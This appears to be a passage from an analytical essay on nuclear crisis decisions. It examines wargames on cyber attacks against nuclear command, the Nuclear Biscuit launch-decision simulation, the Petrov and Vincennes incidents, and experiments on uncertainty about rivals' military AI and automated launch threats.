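The game provides good evidence that the tool made nuclear use more likely, but hardly any that being vulnerable as well made it less likely. All nine teams that used nuclear weapons had the tool. Assuming 28 teams in each group, this would happen only about one time in 700 if the handouts had no effect on nuclear use. The rate of nuclear use was 21 per cent in the tool-only group and 11 per cent in the group that was also vulnerable. But if the vulnerability made no difference to teams with the tool, six or more of the nine would still fall in the tool-only group nearly one time in four.

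None of the 28 vulnerable teams without the tool used nuclear weapons first, but this result also needs some care. Even if one in ten such teams would do so, a sample of 28 would contain no cases about one time in 20. A game of this size can therefore only just rule out a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, which would be a terrible risk.

#### Fear had a part

Fear led some teams in the game to attack a nuclear command system, which is itself a kind of first strike. One team with both the tool and the vulnerability assumed that Other State had already compromised its system, and decided to hack first to "buy time in preventing nuclear attack". Another player feared that Other State was about to launch.

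In the first scenario, teams that had the tool but were vulnerable themselves used it about half as often as teams that had only the tool, so their vulnerability seems to have restrained them. But in the second, when an attack looked close, 92 per cent of them used it. The threshold model predicts this change if q rises while the tool keeps C low. Fear alone did not lead any team to use nuclear weapons, but fear combined with a promising tool may have led several to attack the system that controls those weapons.

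The vulnerable teams may also have held back partly because they felt helpless. One player explained that, because of Other State's hack, the team didn't think it could use its weapons. A leader who doubts that a launch order will get through has less reason to give it, however frightened they are. In a real crisis, a government might believe that its weapons still work but soon won't, and the pressure to use them early would be stronger.

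### Giving up control to keep the deterrent

Some vulnerable teams responded to the threat differently, by making sure their weapons would fire even if the cabinet lost contact with them. They turned to automatic launch or predelegation, which leaves the launch decision to lower commanders. One team planned to emphasise "dead hand orders", a reference to the Soviet system. Another wanted to protect its command system by switching to "an autonomous level".

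These teams had sensible motives. Several wanted to deter Other State from using its hack by making retaliation certain. Their leaders would also face less pressure to strike early, because their weapons would no longer depend on a link that the enemy could cut.

Delegating launch authority raises the risk of a launch that nobody at the top wants. One team with both the tool and the vulnerability delegated authority as early as the first scenario. It told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform Other State. Another team, which had the vulnerability but no tool, planned to cut off Other State's nuclear command and announce that all its own nuclear sites, including submarines, could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Under that plan, a local commander who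 lost radio contact would have to decide whether the cause was a hack, a broken cable or defeat.

The evidence is mainly quotations from plans and surveys, so it shows that some of the players' cabinets found an automatic response reasonable, but not how common that view would be among real cabinets. Schneider and colleagues see this as a second form of misplaced certainty, because these players replaced doubt about the hack with trust in an automatic response. No handout suggested that such a response would work properly. The players also did not choose between particular machines, and "automation" could have meant anything from a simple timer to an AI system.

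Many teams with the tool considered hacking less escalatory than bombing, partly because it was covert. But at least one team on the other side had ordered nuclear retaliation for such an attack. No team played against another, but if these plans had been carried out against each other, a government that thought it was choosing the milder option could have started a nuclear war.

### Was it overconfidence?

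Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the tool produced the most dangerous behaviour. Their results show that teams became more aggressive when they had a tool they believed in. It is harder to establish whether they believed in it too much, because the organisers had told them it would probably work.

A cabinet that accepts such a description and acts on it is not overconfident about the hack. Under the rules of the game, its C really is lower, and a calm, well-calibrated leader might use the tool too. The game also could not show that a team had been too optimistic, because nobody played Other State and the organisers never decided whether an attack had succeeded.

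The best evidence of overconfidence comes from teams that counted on a weapon without any evidence that they had it. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams that had not received the tool still planned to hack Other State's nuclear command, often as the central element of their plans, although their handouts stated that they had no access to the system. One such team, with neither the tool nor the vulnerability, planned to prevent a nuclear attack this way. Some players may just have picked the option because it looked useful, or assumed that a modern state could develop access in time.

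Players also read nearly identical descriptions of the tool and the vulnerability but treated them differently. They tended to trust the tool, yet many vulnerable teams planned to patch their own system even though they had read that nobody knew how to fix it. Believing one description while doubting the other is inconsistent, and it looks like bias because both judgements favoured the players' own side.

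The plans to follow the hack with air strikes may also be overconfident. According to the handout, the hack would leave Other State unable to launch for an unknown length of time. A team that needed hours to find and bomb the missiles was assuming that the effect would last that long. It made the same mistake as the general who was sure about the number of launchers, by relying on a figure that nobody had.

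A clearer test would vary the tool's stated chance of success. Some teams would read that it worked 90 per cent of the time, others 60 or 30 per cent, and each team would write down its own estimate before choosing what to do. If teams that read 30 per cent acted like those that read 90, overconfidence would be the likely explanation. If aggression fell with the stated chance, the original result would mostly reflect a reasonable response to a very good weapon. Schneider and colleagues, who had not expected teams to trust the tool so much, also recommend testing other descriptions of it.

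### From cyber weapons to AI

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the tool in the game extreme so that, if it had no effect, they could conclude that weaker tools would have none either. They write that such a capability is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised command system with very few backups. The tool did have an effect, but probably a larger one than real cyber weapons would have.

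Cyber weapons also differ from many AI systems in the damage they do. Schneider told The Record, a news site, that people respond differently to cyberattacks than to physical ones. She suspects this is because the damage is virtual and takes time to trace, which gives people some emotional distance and room to think. If she is right, a country whose ships are burning after an attack by AI-guided drones might not show the same restraint as the hacked teams.

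She also explains that planners can't save a cyberattack for later as they can a bombing plan, because networks change and an attack that worked two hours ago may no longer work. A state that has access to an adversary's network therefore has a reason to use it soon. An AI system that helps defend a fleet doesn't stop working in this way, so its owner has less reason to hurry.

The closest AI equivalent of the hacking tool would be a system that located most of an enemy's missile trucks or submarines. It too would appear to offer a way to disarm a nuclear rival, but only for a short time, because the trucks move. Leaders who believed in it might therefore behave like the teams with the tool, though this is an inference from one kind of technology to another. They would first have to trust the system, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tests that kind of trust in a target-identification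 task. An AI adviser might also favor a strike if told it was likely to work, since *The Prompt War* (2025) found that a high stated chance of success was among the strongest predictors of a language model's choice to intervene.

The AI defence in the carrier group wargame is a much weaker parallel, because it wouldn't take away the enemy's ability to retaliate. The choice of automation is more directly relevant. Vulnerable teams wanted machines to fire because they feared losing contact with their forces, and leaders could fear the same thing from a hacker or an AI-guided attack on their command posts.

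Schneider and colleagues recommend making nuclear command networks harder to disable as a whole by using fewer central hubs and more alternative routes. This would protect the deterrent without giving the launch decision to a machine or a junior officer. It would also make an attacker less sure that a hack would work, and in their game doubt mostly led to restraint. States that fear AI tracking could try to create similar doubt with decoys and irregular movements. But a decoy that fools the enemy's software without anyone noticing might instead encourage a strike, since an attacker who believes it has found every launcher has less reason to hesitate.

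## Deciding in minutes: stress and false warnings

Doubt restrains leaders only if they have time to act on it. Intercontinental missiles reach their targets in about 30 minutes, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. A government that wants to fire back before the missiles land has to detect them, brief its leader and send the order within that time. An American president would have about 15 minutes to decide.

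### What a deadline does to a choice

Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, tested whether hurried people choose force more often. They asked 1,253 American adults to imagine leading the United States while a rival massed troops on the border of a smaller country important to American interests. The rival had no nuclear weapons, had half the strength of the American forces in the region, and had ignored a demand to withdraw. Participants could continue with diplomacy or order air strikes.

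In a study by Rathbun and colleagues, some participants read that a rapid response was necessary and saw a timer count down from 15 seconds. The others were told to weigh the pros and cons and had to wait at least 30 seconds. The hurried group took 7 seconds on average and the slow group 43. An estimated 28 per cent of the hurried group chose air strikes, compared with 21 per cent of the slow group. The researchers also told half the participants that they had already threatened the rival with military consequences, which had a similar effect to the time limit.

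The difference of seven percentage points has more than one possible cause. No participants answered at their own pace, so the deadline may have made people more aggressive, or the enforced wait may have made them less so. The words "a rapid response is necessary" may also have suggested that an invasion was imminent, which is a reason to strike as well as to hurry. Finally, choices made within seconds in an online survey may not reliably predict choices made within minutes in a situation room.

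Rathbun and colleagues explain the result by evolution. Someone who hits back without thinking is a more convincing opponent than someone visibly weighing the consequences, so quick retaliation may have protected our ancestors. In a separate survey of 1,615 Americans, people who trusted their hunches believed more strongly that the United States must show resolve. A computer analysis of 142 million words of American diplomatic records from the Cold War found a similar association in officials' language. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that time pressure changes officials' decisions.

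A deadline probably also reduces the number of options a leader considers. In Weiner's survey experiment, more people held back when "don't launch" was on the list. Those who switched had tended to pick the strike with the fewest casualties. She told Scientific American that they lacked the presence of mind to ask for a fourth option when she offered three. People with less time to think should depend even more on the options they are given, though this is an inference.

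The first interpretation of events may also go unchallenged. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf, whose work features in Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world*, warns that if a president opens a meeting with an opinion, subordinates are less likely to contradict it. A short meeting gives them fewer chances to do so. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) includes such effects in a formal model, but it assumes that stress and bias increase a leader's errors and that more time reduces them, so the model isn't evidence for either claim.

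### The Nuclear Biscuit

Weiner and Moritz Kütt of IFSH built a virtual-reality simulation of the president's 15 minutes. They named it the Nuclear Biscuit after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Borger (2021) describes playing it in his Guardian article *‘15 minutes to save the world’*.

The player starts at the president's desk. A siren sounds, and a military aide leads the player to an underground situation room, where officials report that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. They believe with high confidence that the missiles are heading for the United States, most likely for the silos that hold its land-based missiles, and expect two million Americans to die. A general adds that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before the clock reaches zero.

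The aide then lays out three options, none of which is to wait. A limited strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases would kill 5 to 15 million people. A larger strike on the same kinds of target would kill 10 to 25 million, and one that also hit industry and the Russian leadership would kill 30 to 45 million.

Borger missed part of the briefing because the siren was still going, and it took him a few minutes to remember that he could order someone to turn it off. He asked whether hackers could have faked the warning, and nobody could rule it out. An aide asked how he would face the country if he failed to respond. He rejected all three options and gave orders to attack only if the first missiles landed and proved to be real. Then he froze for the last few minutes, unable to think of anything else to do.

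Other players were uncertain too, but most of them launched. Weiner told Borger, "I think some people pick an option just because they want to be over." If she is right, some players launched mainly to end an unpleasant experience, which waiting could not do, and their decision had little to do with Russia.

#### How many launched

According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where the project was based, data collection ran from September to December 2021, and the participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The study consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner and Kütt don't specify in their public summaries what differed between the experimental groups.

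About 90 per cent of the 79 participants reportedly chose to launch, which fits Kütt's remark to Borger that very few decided not to respond. But Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, gives the share as two-thirds. The podcast page also mentions seven or eight minutes to decide, so its figure may come from another version of the simulation. Or the two figures may differ in how they count players like Borger, who ordered retaliation only after impact.

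Other researchers should now be able to check this against transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited them in a public archive as *Nuclear Biscuit*, with release set for 1 December 2025. The deposit lists no related publication, and the two do not seem to have published a paper with the full results, which the project team had expected in 2024.

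Even the lower figure is alarming, but it doesn't show that the short deadline caused the launches. Showing that would require comparing these players with others who had an hour or no deadline. The three options and the aide's question also pushed players towards retaliation. Global Zero, which helped to pay for the simulation, campaigns against launch on warning, and the scenario illustrates its case well. The scenario could still be realistic, but other plausible scenarios might put less pressure on a president to fire.

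Using amateurs to study how leaders would decide is less of a problem here than in most experiments, because presidents may also have little practice. According to Borger, the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision.

#### Retaliation that could be a first strike

The Nuclear Biscuit contains no AI. Its players believe the enemy has already fired, so it doesn't test preemption in the strict sense. But if the warning is false, their "retaliation" is the first strike, and the other side will see it as an unprovoked attack.

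Launching before the deadline matters less than it seems to, because American submarines could still retaliate after the silos were destroyed. Cerf points out that the idea of a strict deadline predates the United States having an arsenal likely to survive a first strike. Suppose that firing the silo missiles in time, instead of retaliating later from submarines, has a benefit of 1 for the president, and that starting a nuclear war by mistake has a harm of 100. Launching then makes sense only if the chance that the warning is real exceeds 100/101, or about 99 per cent. With a benefit of 10, the threshold would still be 91 per cent. "High confidence" from a sensor system might not be enough, and most players never learned what probability it stood for.

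Weiner and Kütt concluded that a president facing an incoming strike may not behave as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. In a November 2025 lecture, Weiner went further and argued that emotion and intuition dominate such decisions and that people may form their preferences on the spot. Her evidence best supports the claim about preferences, since adding one line to a list changed what people chose. A high launch rate is weaker evidence about emotion, because a calm person who accepted the general's account might also have launched.

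### A false alarm near Moscow

Some officers have had to judge such warnings in real life. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Three and a half weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov judged the alarm to be false. No missiles arrived, and investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

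The Soviet government kept the incident secret, so most of what historians know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He recalled thinking that the Americans would start a war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Still, he put the odds that the attack was real at about 50-50. Accounts differ on what he did next. Deccan Herald reports that he did not send the warning to his superiors, but Petrov said he telephoned them and reported a malfunction.

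Petrov's expectations about a real attack kept him from believing the machine's false warning. He also described a gut feeling that something was wrong, which complicates the theory that intuition favours retaliation. An officer who knows a system's weaknesses may have intuitions that a survey participant lacks.

Petrov's main argument would not have exposed every false alarm, though. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into the American warning system, and its screens showed a large Soviet attack. The 299 missiles in the Nuclear Biscuit would also have been enough to look like a real attack by Petrov's reasoning.

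Petrov's case supports only limited conclusions. He could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the attack as real. He may have been badly frightened and still judged well. He also told the story after events had proved him right, and an officer who dismissed a real attack for the same reasons would have a very different reputation.

### An airliner over the Gulf

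On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, an automated air defence system, but its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. A US Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis recorded. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, yet crew members told Rogers that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship.

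The error seems to have started with one wrong identification, when a sailor reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still set to the airport's position after the airliner had moved on. Fogarty's investigators concluded that stress may then have led the crew to unconsciously distort later data to fit the attack they expected. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

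The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around the Fourth of July, and Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. A year earlier, missiles from an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark, which had failed to defend itself. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. He let the aircraft come closer than he had first intended, but it did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

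Rogers's decision comes closer to preemption than anything in the Nuclear Biscuit, because he ordered the missiles fired in the belief that an attack on his ship was seconds away. In the threshold model, each mistaken report raised q, the estimated chance of attack, and the memory of the Stark kept D, the harm he expected from being struck first, high.

Aegis worked as designed, but the crew misread it. The large displays in front of Rogers did not show altitude. Operators had to compare successive readings on a small screen to work out whether the plane was climbing, while the ship was manoeuvring hard and firing at boats. Fogarty's team recommended better displays. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, also followed the aircraft and judged that it was no threat, though his ship was not in a gun battle.

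The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides differed in temperament and in what their crews told them, so stress may not explain the whole disaster. It is also unclear how much fear, as opposed to expectation, led the Vincennes to fire. Nobody measured how frightened the sailors were, and a calm crew with the same false F-14 report might have fired as well. The sailors also gave their statements after they knew whom they had killed.

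Neither always trusting the machine nor always distrusting its attack warnings would have worked for both Petrov and the Vincennes, because Petrov's system reported an attack that wasn't happening, while the data on the Vincennes were correct. How much a warning should change a person's mind also depends on how rare real attacks are.

### Does AI take time or give it?

People who study nuclear risk often warn that AI will leave leaders less time to decide. CSIS's *On the Horizon* (2025) lists AI among the technologies that "compress decision times". If one side can find targets and order strikes in minutes, the other has less time to work out what it is seeing, telephone the enemy or make a reassuring move and wait for a reply. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, add that AI-enabled deception can outpace verification. Leaders might need hours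 to disprove a convincing forgery that took seconds to send.

The opposite argument is that faster analysis software leaves the leader more time to think. This is true if the deadline is fixed. A missile's flight takes 30 minutes whatever software the defender uses, so cutting the analysis from ten minutes to four gives the leader six more. Earlier detection would help in the same way, but it can also force a judgment on weaker evidence. Petrov's satellites could report a launch well before ground radar could confirm it, so he had to judge the warning while the radar evidence was still minutes away.

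Even if AI speeds up a defender's analysis, the leader has less time to decide if it shortens the attack by more. Suppose a conventional attack takes 60 minutes to prepare and deliver, and the defender needs 20 of them to recognise it. The leader has 40 minutes left. If AI halves the attacker's time to 30 minutes and cuts the defender's analysis to five, the leader has 25 minutes, 15 fewer than before. The argument that AI gives leaders more time and the argument that it gives them less can therefore both be right, the first mainly about missiles already in flight and the second about fast conventional war.

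The Maven exercises and the campaign against Iran provide good evidence that AI speeds up staff work, but a military can use the time saved to carry out more strikes instead of deliberating longer. The experiment by Rathbun and colleagues supports one step of the pessimistic argument, that hurried people choose force somewhat more often, but it did not test whether AI will hurry them. Nobody seems to have simulated the same crisis with and without AI and measured how long the leaders deliberated.

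Extra minutes may not help much if the difficulty lies in the decision itself. A president who gets six more minutes could spend them hearing the same three options again. According to the European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026), AI decision support promises speed and precision but introduces its own biases. Weiner, in her interview with Riles, also doubts that AI will solve the problem.

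Slovic and his co-authors therefore want "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strike options, in the same format, and they want deliberate delays that protect time for slow reasoning. Such delays might suit a cabinet that still has an hour to decide, but they would not suit a ship's captain who has less than four minutes.

Global Zero proposes removing the deadline for deciding on a nuclear launch altogether, by ending launch on warning and phasing out land-based missiles. A president who did not have to fire before impact could wait to see whether the warning was real, which would gain far more time than software could save within a 30-minute missile flight. If a country ended launch on warning but kept its silos, an enemy might expect to destroy the missiles on the ground, and so have more to gain by striking first. This risk is smaller the more a country can rely on its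 submarines, so it is smaller for the United States than for a state whose few missiles are all on land.

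## Not knowing what AI can do

Both sides in a nuclear crisis know roughly how long a missile takes to arrive, but they know much less about each other's AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. Rivals will therefore probably disagree about how AI changes the balance of power.

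Such a disagreement can rule out a settlement. In the earlier example, two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. If each believes that its AI has raised its own chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of the territory can give both that much.

Those two governments are too sure of their AI. It is less clear how a government will act if it knows it is unsure what AI can do. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, new technology can upset policymakers' expectations and their organisations' routines during a crisis, with possibly catastrophic results. But in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, teams with reason to doubt their own nuclear command system mostly held back. Their doubts concerned a cyber vulnerability, and doubts about AI may affect decisions differently.

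### A rival with unknown AI

In early 2023 CSIS, a think tank in Washington, ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, which had promised to defend Orange State, a small ally that had a maritime dispute with Green's rival, Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their views of China or the United States.

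The players were split at random between two rooms, and all read the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed group read that the extent of Purple's AI was known and that the two sides were about equal. The uninformed group knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how its leaders used it.

The crisis had three rounds. The players did not know that CSIS had scripted Purple's moves to escalate no matter what Green did. In the first round nobody had fired yet, and each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure, with six options for each, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most severe).

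In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, killing four of Green's military advisers and up to 20 of Orange's personnel. In the third round, Purple attacked Green itself with conventional weapons, hitting early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, bomber airfields and ports that served Green's submarines. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces, and Purple threatened that it might have to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again.

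After each attack, the players chose a military response and said which part of Purple's military network it should hit: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. They also rated how likely their response was to lead to nuclear escalation.

| What CSIS compared | Informed group | Uninformed group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest responses (level 1), first round | 10 | 4 | Not for severity overall |
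| Middling responses (level 3), first round | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | Not for severity overall |
| Preferred target | Decision-making and processing | Weapons | No |
| Judged risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Response to the attack on Green | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes | Yes |

The counts in the first two rows are of responses, not people, because each player chose three.

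#### What the players were thinking

The informed players mostly saw the first round as a contest between human leaders. They expected Purple's AI to detect even weak signals, so they could act mildly while looking for a way out. They worried that its warning software might misread extra surveillance as preparation for an attack. But they reasoned that software trained on past events would assign war a low probability, since states often step up surveillance and rarely go to war.

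That argument works for software that only estimates probabilities. But the designers of a warning system may fear a missed attack far more than a false alarm, and so set the system to react to weak evidence. CSIS also expects that a human would check the software's conclusions, but that check helps only if the person has the time and confidence to overrule the software.

The uninformed players wanted above all to find out what they were facing. They discussed mediation by a third country, moving ships and aircraft away from Purple, and sending more surveillance to learn how Purple used its AI. They knew Purple might respond to the surveillance by deploying forces, but thought the information was worth the risk. CSIS interprets their preference for middling responses as probing, or applying enough pressure to see how the rival reacts. CSIS also saw more diplomatic outreach in this group,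 so their choices weren't simply more warlike.

Once the fighting started, the two groups also gave different reasons for their targets. Informed players talked about disrupting Purple's decision-making to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond. They were wary of hitting the large data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications that civilians need. Uninformed players preferred to destroy weapons, because that would weaken Purple's ability to retaliate however good its AI was. Some also feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and make bad advice worse.

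In the last round, the informed players chose limited strikes, which they saw as signals to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate" and used a heavier conventional strike to make up for what they didn't know. Purple had already attacked, so this was not preemption. But CSIS points to a possible new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests its rival's capabilities to reduce its own uncertainty and the rival mistakes the test for an attack.

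### How much 29 players can show

The difference in the last round is the game's most interesting result, but the evidence for it is weak. CSIS compared the groups in at least six ways: the mix of responses, their severity, the targets, the judged nuclear risk in each of two rounds, and the strength of the final strikes. If AI knowledge had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 26 per cent of the time.

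The players also talked to each other. If each exercise had one informed room and one uninformed room, there were only four separate discussions. By luck alone, the uninformed room would be more aggressive in both exercises one time in four.

The same caution applies to the signalling counts. The percentages imply about 39 choices in each group, or 13 players making three choices each. That gives 26 players in total, slightly fewer than the 29 who took part. If the choices were independent, a gap as large as the one between 36 and 60 per cent would arise by chance roughly one time in 20. But they weren't independent, and level 3 stands out partly because the groups happened to differ most there.

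The small groups also weaken the game's reassuring results. CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities did not affect how players managed the crisis, and that the game contradicts the view of AI as inherently escalatory. But groups of 14 or 15 reliably reveal only huge effects, such as a rise from 30 to 80 per cent in the share of players who choose some option. It would be safer to say that the game found no huge effect, since a smaller effect on the risk of nuclear war could still matter a great deal.

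The informed players learned what Purple's AI could do, and also that it was no better than their own. The uninformed players may therefore have hit harder because they imagined a superior AI and feared a stronger enemy, not because they were uncertain. CSIS suggests adding groups that face a rival with no AI or with more AI than their own side. A group that knew Purple was ahead would help separate the two explanations.

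The scripted opponent made the groups easier to compare because both faced the same provocations. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes two drawbacks of this choice in another crisis game. Players' actions have no consequences, and players may become less engaged. In the CSIS games, restraint could never succeed because Purple was going to escalate anyway, and no one could find out whether the harder strikes would have made Purple back down or use its nuclear weapons.

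An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that a game played only once or twice is valuable for showing how players reach their decisions, as well as what they decide. On that view, the CSIS games are most useful for showing the players' reasoning. The games show that experienced people can persuade themselves to strike harder because they don't understand a rival's AI, but not how often this would happen.

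One set of larger studies suggests that uncertainty about a military technology may not often affect decisions in a crisis. Sinnott (2024), in *The cyber spiral?*, surveyed practitioners about crises involving older and newer military technology. Uncertainty about the technology had almost no effect on their decisions, but their assessment of the risk of escalation mattered a lot. The newer technology was mainly cyber operations, which the practitioners considered much less escalatory than physical attacks, so the result may not apply to AI that guides missiles.

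Sinnott also examined records of Cold War wargames and found little evidence that dramatic moves changed what players already believed about their opponents. Players were more likely to underestimate an opponent's resolve than to overestimate it. These findings count against the uninformed group's plan, which relied on Purple understanding a heavy strike as a message.

### When AI is in charge

Christopher Whyte, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, has found more hesitation than boldness. According to the school, he ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals for the article *Bolts from the blue*. Participants faced a crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, or with an AI system that had authority to make decisions itself.

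Participants who had AI only as a tool behaved much like people in an ordinary crisis. When AI was in charge of several aspects of the response, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. The school's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they can't be compared directly with the CSIS results.

Whyte attributes the hesitation to combined uncertainty about what the system can do, who is really in command, and who is morally responsible for the outcome. Only the first concerns AI's capabilities. An officer who understood a system perfectly might still hesitate to let it decide. The simulations changed the system's authority along with its novelty, so its authority may also have contributed to the hesitation.

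In another experiment, Whyte put the AI on the attacker's side. According to the VCU Wilder School, almost 700 emergency-management and security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia responded to a scenario in which a foreign government interfered in an election in their country. Some learned that human hackers were responsible, others that the hackers had help from AI, and others that a "strategic" AI program was directing the whole attack.

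Those facing the strategic AI were the most hesitant. They doubted their training and asked for more intelligence, while the other two groups generally followed their training. Experience and education influenced how people responded to AI-assisted hackers, but not how they responded to the strategic AI.

A small minority did the opposite, taking risks and acting against their training when faced with the AI-based threat. These participants believed that AI could eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports the same pattern. People who saw AI as a full replacement for what they do were no longer cautious, and education did little to encourage prudence among them. The paper describes its participants as coming from across the United States, so it may cover only the American part of the sample.

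The reckless minority is a reason to doubt that uncertainty makes people dangerous. They seem to have been unusually certain about AI, and perhaps saw no point in waiting for reports if a machine would soon outclass them anyway. This would fit the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, in which the aggressive teams were those that trusted a powerful cyber weapon. But Whyte could not assign people their beliefs about AI. Those who expect it to replace them may also be more impulsive or less attached to their jobs, and either trait could explain their behaviour.

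None of these experiments offered a simple choice between striking first and holding back, and election interference is very different from a missile attack. The experiments also didn't induce fear or anger. A calm professional could doubt a manual written for human hackers, even though doubting one's training may feel like fear.

Whyte's earlier work suggests that caution about AI may be easy to remove. *Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reports two experiments on cyber conflict in which technical expertise helped decision-makers judge whether an input was useful and credible. When they thought a human was in the loop, expertise helped less and they were willing to act on less information. That is reasonable if the human really checks the machine's work, but if the human only approves what appears on a screen, decision-makers become less cautious even though the reason for caution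 remains.

### Waiting, probing and hitting harder

The CSIS and Whyte findings may have a common cause, even though uncertainty about AI went with stronger strikes in one and hesitation in the other. People who don't understand what they are facing want to find out, and what they do depends on how dangerous it is to wait.

The threshold model can show this, again with invented numbers. A leader who believes that waiting carries a 65 per cent chance of losing 100 will strike first if doing so means a certain loss of 60, and further intelligence about the enemy's AI has no value.

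Suppose the cost depends on that AI. A strike will cost 30 if the AI is poor and 90 if it is good. The leader thinks both equally likely, so the average cost of a strike is still 60. But a leader who can find out first will strike only if the AI is poor, and otherwise hold back. The expected loss is then halfway between 30 and 65, or 47.5, as long as the enemy doesn't attack in the meantime. Waiting is now better than striking, even though the average cost of a strike hasn't changed, only because the leader is uncertain and can learn more.

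The delay is not worthwhile if an attack is too likely to come during it. With these numbers, the leader should strike at once if the chance of an attack during the delay is above about 36 per cent. Whyte's participants asked for another report, which they could do at little risk. By the last round of the CSIS games, Purple was already bombing Green's airfields, so waiting to learn more about its AI would have been dangerous.

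This reconciliation is an inference, and the CSIS result is so weak that the difference it explains may not be real. Researchers could test it by running the same crisis while varying whether players know what the rival's AI can do and whether the rival is likely to attack while they find out. If the explanation is right, uninformed players should ask for more intelligence when waiting is safe and use more force when it isn't.

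Hesitation can save lives, but it can also lead to deaths, as it may have when the USS Stark failed to defend itself. In Whyte's election scenario, the interference could continue while officials asked for more reports. A commander who distrusts an AI defence system may leave it off until missiles are already on their way, too late to learn how it behaves.

Gathering intelligence before deciding whether to use force can also provoke an attack. A drone sent to study the enemy's air defences looks much like one sent to prepare an attack on them. If it makes the enemy more nervous, an attack becomes more likely during the delay meant to make the decision safer. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) found in *Algorithms and Influence* that national security experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence. A cautious leader may therefore ask for another source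 to confirm the first.

### Would it help to know?

If uncertainty is dangerous, states might benefit from telling each other more about their AI. CSIS recommends that rivals discuss how their systems affect escalation before a crisis starts. It also suggests that future arms control may depend less on counting weapons than on agreeing which parts of each other's networks not to attack.

Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed how to "spoof and confuse" the software that helped Purple's leaders understand the crisis. They wanted to gain an advantage without escalation, but a government that expects rivals to interfere with its software has good reason to keep it secret. Revealing the rules its AI must follow, such as who has to approve a launch, would be safer than revealing how the AI recognises a threat, though rivals would still have to decide whether to believe the government.

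A state might also advertise its AI to frighten people. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether a nuclear threat is more convincing when a machine will carry it out. They surveyed British Members of Parliament and two samples of the public, the first with 800 people. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

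Respondents then read a second version, in which Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In half the cases he would make the final decision himself, and in the other half he had handed it to an AI system that would launch automatically. The reasoning comes from Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out the window and can no longer swerve, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

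Explicit threats were more credible than the vague warning and made people more willing to give in. All three samples provided some evidence that automating a threat made it even more credible or effective, but the evidence was inconsistent. Members of the public also thought the automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch, though the politicians did not. Compared with the vague warning, the automated threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending, so a state that succeeds with such a threat may face a better-armed opponent next time.

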